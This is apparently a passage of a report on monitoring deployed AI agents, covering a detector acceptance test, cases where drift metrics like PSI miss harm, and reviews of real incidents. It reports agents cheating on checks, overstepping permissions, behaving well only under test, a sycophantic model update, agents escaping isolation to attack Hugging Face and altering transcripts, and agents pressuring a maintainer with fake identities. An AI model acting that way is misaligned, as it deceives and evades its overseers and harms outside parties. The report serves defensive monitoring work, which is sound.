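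Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detectors of attacks on a large company's systems, not of hijacked agents, but the main measure is one an employer needs: the share of attacks found with no more than ten false alarms a day. In a simulated company with 415,040 logged events a day, simple pattern matching found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. The recommended system combines weak signals about the same person or device and has a language model review some of the alerts. It found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day.

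Canale also set thresholds for the system's main detection methods on some simulated worlds and tested them on seven others. False alarms averaged about ten, but the better methods exceeded the false-alarm limit in two to four of the seven worlds. The recommended system detected 88% of the types of attack its rules had been tuned for, but only 17% of other types. On real login records from a US laboratory, the methods found almost nothing within the limit. The system therefore meets the first recommendation well, and Canale's tests show that it would fail in a company with new kinds of attack or poorer logs.

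### An acceptance procedure

The shop can turn these lessons into a test that a detector must pass before anyone relies on it. The example assumes 2,000 sessions a week.

1. **Estimate the base rate.** Define a harmful session in writing, then have staff read a random sample. If 10 of 500 sessions are harmful, the base rate is probably between 1% and 4%, and a detector with rates of 80% and 5% would have a precision between 0.14 and 0.40. If none of the 500 is harmful, the base rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Past incidents give a lower limit, and the shop should calculate precision for several values in between.

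2. **Count alarms per analyst per day.** If an alarm takes 15 minutes and one analyst has two hours a day, the limit is 8 alarms a day, or 40 in a working week. At a 2% base rate, the detector above would raise 130 a week (32 correct and 98 false). To stay within 40 while still catching 32 harmful sessions, it could raise only 8 false alarms among 1,960 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

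3. **Collect realistic test cases.** The harmless ones should be ordinary sessions from the shop's own traffic, plus a separate group that resembles fraud, such as large but legitimate refunds. The harmful ones can come from past incidents and from staged attacks on a copy of the agent. Small tests are deceptive. A detector with a false-positive rate of 2%, five times the limit, would raise no false alarm on 100 harmless sessions 13% of the time. If it catches 16 of 20 attacks, its true detection rate could be anything from 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100, the range is 71% to 87%.

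4. **Fix the threshold beforehand.** Choose it on one set of sessions, write it down together with the results that would lead the shop to reject the detector, and then test it on later weeks. Don't adjust it after seeing those results.

5. **Hold out tools and types of attack.** If the shop trains its own detector, it should leave one tool and one kind of fraud out of the training data and include them in the test. For a purchased detector, it can rename the refund tool or add one for store credit. It should also add harmless text to the staged attacks to see whether the detector still catches them.

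6. **Run the detector silently for a month.** Staff read its alarms, but nothing blocks or delays a payment because of them. They also read a random sample of sessions it did not flag, since alarms alone can't reveal what it missed. The shop should look at the worst days as well as the average, because an analyst who can handle 8 alarms may skim 25.

7. **Retest after every update.** This includes changes to the agent's model, prompt or tools as well as to the detector. Rescoring old traces is enough when only the detector has changed. After a change to the agent, the shop has to stage the attacks again, because the new version may respond to them differently. Some of the attacks should stay secret from whoever tunes the detector. Growth also calls for a retest. At 20,000 sessions a week, a detector that just met the limit would raise 400 alarms for an analyst who can read 40. When Canale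 made the simulated company ten times as large, the share of attacks found by one of the better methods within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%.

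## Cases in which harm occurs and drift stays low

A drift metric measures how far an agent's behavior has moved from a baseline, whether or not that baseline was acceptable. An agent that has done harm at the same rate since its first day therefore has no drift. Drift can also stay low when new harmful actions are rare, become more common only slowly, or differ from ordinary actions in ways the metric doesn't measure.

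### A steady rate of cheating

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they pass the check on a task without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates over 25 scenarios: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

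Suppose a company deploys one of these agents, and a judge correctly labels every session as honest or cheating. The table shows the PSI of those labels for three invented histories that start from the tracker's rates.

| Cheating rate in the baseline | Cheating rate now | PSI | Alarm at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.9% | 50.9% | 0 | No |
| 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.055 | No |
| 62.8% | 40% | 0.21 | Yes |

The drift detector raises an alarm only for the agent that has improved, not for the one that cheats in half its sessions or the one that now cheats five times as often as before.

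An absolute limit on the cheating rate addresses this failure. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At ten chances a day, even a rate of 0.8% means about 29 cheats a year.

A limit makes sense only for the test it was written for. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's scenarios. The shop should therefore compare models by their published rates but set its limit on something it can count in its own traffic, such as rule violations per 1,000 sessions.

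Permission violations can be just as steady. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its permissions in 57% of runs. Violation rates hardly varied when they repeated the runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every model. They repeated the same tasks with the same models, so this doesn't show what happens over months of use, but it suggests that a high violation rate can occur without drift.

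Harm can also grow while the rate of violations stays constant. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that the consequences of cheating may grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. The same applies when a company gives an agent more power. A limit of 5 violations per 1,000 sessions might suit an agent that can refund up to $100, but not one that can refund $5,000.

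The limit also has to allow for violations that the judge misses. AISI used a language model to count cheating by comparing each agent's actions with stated rules, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. If the shop's judge catches 60% of violations and the true limit is 5 per 1,000 sessions, the alarm should go off at 3 detected violations per 1,000.

### One export in 1,000 calls

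Suppose a configuration error gives the refund agent a tool that exports the whole customer database, and the agent uses it in one call out of 1,000. That makes ten exports a week. The baseline contains none, so the software gives the empty bin a floor of 0.0001. The exports then add

(0.001 − 0.0001) × ln(0.001 / 0.0001) = 0.002

to the PSI, about a fiftieth of the lower customary cut-off. The PSI would reach 0.1 only if the agent exported the database about 190 times a week. A smaller floor for the empty bin makes little difference. With a floor of 0.000001, the ten exports add 0.007.

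A permission rule covers this case completely. The refund agent never needs to export the database, so the shop should remove the export tool and block any call to it. An alert on the first use of any tool outside the baseline would also work, even if nobody had anticipated this particular tool.

The agent occasionally needs some dangerous tools, such as one for changing a customer's address. PSI gives calls to these tools almost no weight because they are rare, but the shop can review them all for the same reason. Each week, software can list every call to any tool that accounts for less than 1% of calls, and a person can read the list, starting with calls that move money or send data out of the company. If the agent makes 10,000 calls a week, the list will have fewer than 100 calls per tool.

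### A slow rise in refunds

In an earlier example, refunds rose from 20% of the agent's calls to 35%, and lookups fell from 70% to 55%. Suppose this shift happens over ten weeks, at 1.5 percentage points a week, because the agent increasingly pays customers twice. The agent still makes 10,000 calls a week, with an average refund of $62.50.

| Week | Refund share | PSI against the previous week | PSI against the original baseline | Extra refunds paid so far |
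|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | $9,375 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.0012 | 0.021 | $93,750 |
| 7 | 30.5% | 0.0011 | 0.061 | $262,500 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.0011 | 0.12 | $515,625 |

A monitor with a moving baseline has almost no chance of detecting the rise in the refund share. Even without any change, PSI between two weeks of 10,000 independent calls exceeds 0.0012 about one time in twenty, so each step is barely distinguishable from chance. The PSI of each step also falls slightly as the share grows.

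The fixed baseline reveals the change, but at a threshold of 0.1 the alarm comes only in week 10, after the shop has lost half a million dollars. If the shop's history supports a threshold of 0.02, the alarm comes in week 4.

A cap on total refunds would catch the extra payments sooner. The shop normally refunds $125,000 a week, so a cap 10% above that is $137,500. The agent would exceed it in week 2, after about $28,000 in extra payments. The shop would have to raise the cap for holiday sales, and a faulty batch of lamps could also push refunds above it, so staff should read some of the refunds before blaming the agent. But because the cap is in dollars, it is much easier to choose than a PSI threshold, and it doesn't change with last week's data.

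### Ordinary calls with harmful arguments

An agent can also do harm while calling its usual tools in the usual order. Suppose the refund tool takes a card number as an argument, and in ten sessions a week the agent sends the money to a card that didn't pay for the order. It still looks up the order, refunds the correct amount and emails a confirmation.

The share of calls to each tool, the order of calls and the refund amounts are unchanged, so their drift metrics are zero. A metric on the card numbers would be as useless as one on order numbers. The shop could instead monitor whether each refund went back to the original card, but ten mismatches in 2,000 refunds would raise the PSI by only about 0.02, even if the baseline had none.

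Code that compares the two card numbers before each payment finds all ten. It can hold the payment and ask a person, since some customers have a good reason to use another card, such as when the first has expired. For harmful arguments that nobody anticipated, such as a misleading sentence in an email, the shop still needs a judge or a person to read a sample of full sessions.

### Good behavior in tests only

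Rao and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which suggests they may act differently in use. A company that measures drift only on test tasks would miss any such difference.

Suppose the shop replays the same 50 complaints ten times each every week, and the agent never breaks a rule in these 500 runs. In live traffic, it has broken a rule in 1% of its 2,000 weekly sessions since release. Both rates stay the same from week to week, so neither shows drift.

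The shop can find the problem by applying the same rules to tests and live traffic and comparing the violation rates. If the true rate in tests were also 1%, the chance of seeing no violations in 500 independent runs would be 0.7%. The agent may be recognizing tests, or the test complaints may be easier than real ones. In either case, the shop needs better tests and should judge the agent by its live traffic until it has them.

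Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is in use. After an incident in which agents attacked other companies' systems, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during a cybersecurity test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The shop should therefore test its agent with the same prompt, tools and safeguards it will have when customers use it.

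A capable adversary or agent may also adapt to a monitor, so the shop shouldn't depend on a single one.

### What people noticed in five incidents

Companies have published fairly detailed accounts of several failures since 2025. For each failure, the table gives the signal that led the company to act and how long it took.

| Incident | Start | Signal that led to action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
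| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | Early usage and internal signals, including user feedback | 3 days |
| Misrouted requests to Claude | August 5, 2025 | Growing number of user complaints | About 3 weeks |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | User feedback | Not stated, fixed after 15 days |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | At Hugging Face, a combination of anomalies in security data | 2 to 5 days |
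| | | At OpenAI, unusual identity-related API calls | 8 days |
| AISI's cybersecurity test | July 25, 2026 | Data leaving through an anonymity network | 3 days |

None of these accounts attributes detection to a drift metric on the model's outputs or choice of tools, though some are vague about what the signal was.

An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on the ordinary tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. By the Sunday after the release it was clear that something was wrong, though OpenAI doesn't say which of its internal signals showed this.

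This change was large enough that a drift metric could in principle have detected it, but the company would have needed one that measured flattery, and the metrics it did have improved. One of the changes behind the problem was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so more thumbs-up would probably have looked like success. Developers can check for this by scoring a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts for sycophancy before each release. OpenAI said it would add such tests and would block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good.

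**Claude.** Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Users had been complaining since early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

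Although the average was low, the bug misrouted at least one message for about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

If the baseline share of misrouted requests was 0.0001, PSI on the routing would have been 0.035 at the start and 1.2 in the worst hour. A drift alarm would therefore have come more than three weeks after the bug. A count of misrouted requests could have revealed the bug on the first day, because the correct number is zero. Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which should also catch such errors.

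In spring 2026, user feedback again led Anthropic to faults that its tests had missed. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes. One was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. This made Claude forgetful and led it to make odd tool choices. The bug affected only resumed sessions, so averaging over all sessions would have diluted its effect, but comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones might have shown it clearly.

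Another change was an instruction to write shorter answers. It passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt and release risky changes gradually.

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** In July 2026, OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity test with safeguards reduced. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find a way to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It didn't examine OpenAI's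 own detection and response, so the evidence on signals comes from the two companies.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw one agent use a message board and others reach the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say how the team noticed. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents that were scanning the network, and staff traced the activity to the test but decided not to stop it (also reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Another alert followed an outage on July 4, but OpenAI doesn't say what triggered the alert. Staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. Staff repaired the server and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

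The June alert worked, but staff were not required to stop the test when it fired. A rule written in advance would have addressed this failure better than a more sensitive monitor. For example, OpenAI could have required staff to pause any test in which an agent left its permitted network, and to resume it only after someone had explained how the agent got out.

There was also drift that nobody was measuring at the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later review of a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents probed systems outside their task and communicated with each other without permission more often as training went on. A drift metric on either rate could have given an early warning, but OpenAI found the increases only after the incident, using monitors it had improved with lessons from the incident. Some of the probing had earned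 rewards in training, which may have made it more common.

Checks on single actions would probably have helped too. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the sessions involved and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged, so the reviewer's precision is unknown.

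METR's investigators also found that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts they examined. A company should therefore not rely on a record that the agent can change. The shop gets some protection from comparing its traces with the payment provider's records each day.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the best evidence here for looking for unusual activity. The company uses a language model to sort through security data for real threats, and a combination of signals, which it doesn't identify, revealed the intrusion. The attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

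AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who read the code and refused it. Submitting code is normal for a coding agent, so a metric based on tool names would have missed the attack.

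AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI doesn't say whether a fixed rule or a comparison with normal traffic triggered the alert. It had no monitor designed to watch the exercise itself and is now building one that can flag or block forbidden actions as they happen. A drift monitor would have been a poor substitute because one of the exercise's two simulated networks was new and had no history to use as a baseline.

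AISI also says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. Switching to a more capable model is therefore another reason to review an impact rating.

### Where drift metrics earn their place

These failures are a reason to keep drift monitoring and add other checks. Drift monitoring requires little extra work because the traces already contain tool names and times, and the calculation doesn't need a language model. It can also reveal faults that no rule covers.

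Broken data pipelines are the clearest case. If a failed table join sets every customer's account age to zero, and the baseline has ten equal bins, the PSI is above 8, which exceeds any sensible threshold.

A drift metric can also show that a provider has replaced the model behind a general name. Suppose the new model checks orders more carefully and makes twice as many lookups per session. The PSI of the tool shares is then 0.086, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.1 but about 70 times the level that chance alone would exceed in one week out of 20. A threshold based on the shop's own history would therefore detect the change. The extra lookups may be harmless, but staff would know to repeat their tests.

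Stolen credentials often show up as a burst of activity. Suppose a thief uses the refund agent's account to look up 3,000 orders in eight hours, while the agent makes its usual 60 or so calls an hour. Over those eight hours, the PSI of the tool shares is 0.59 and the number of calls is about seven times normal, but over the whole week the PSI is only 0.025. The shop should run this check every few hours and also limit lookups per hour, which could stop the thief before the next check.
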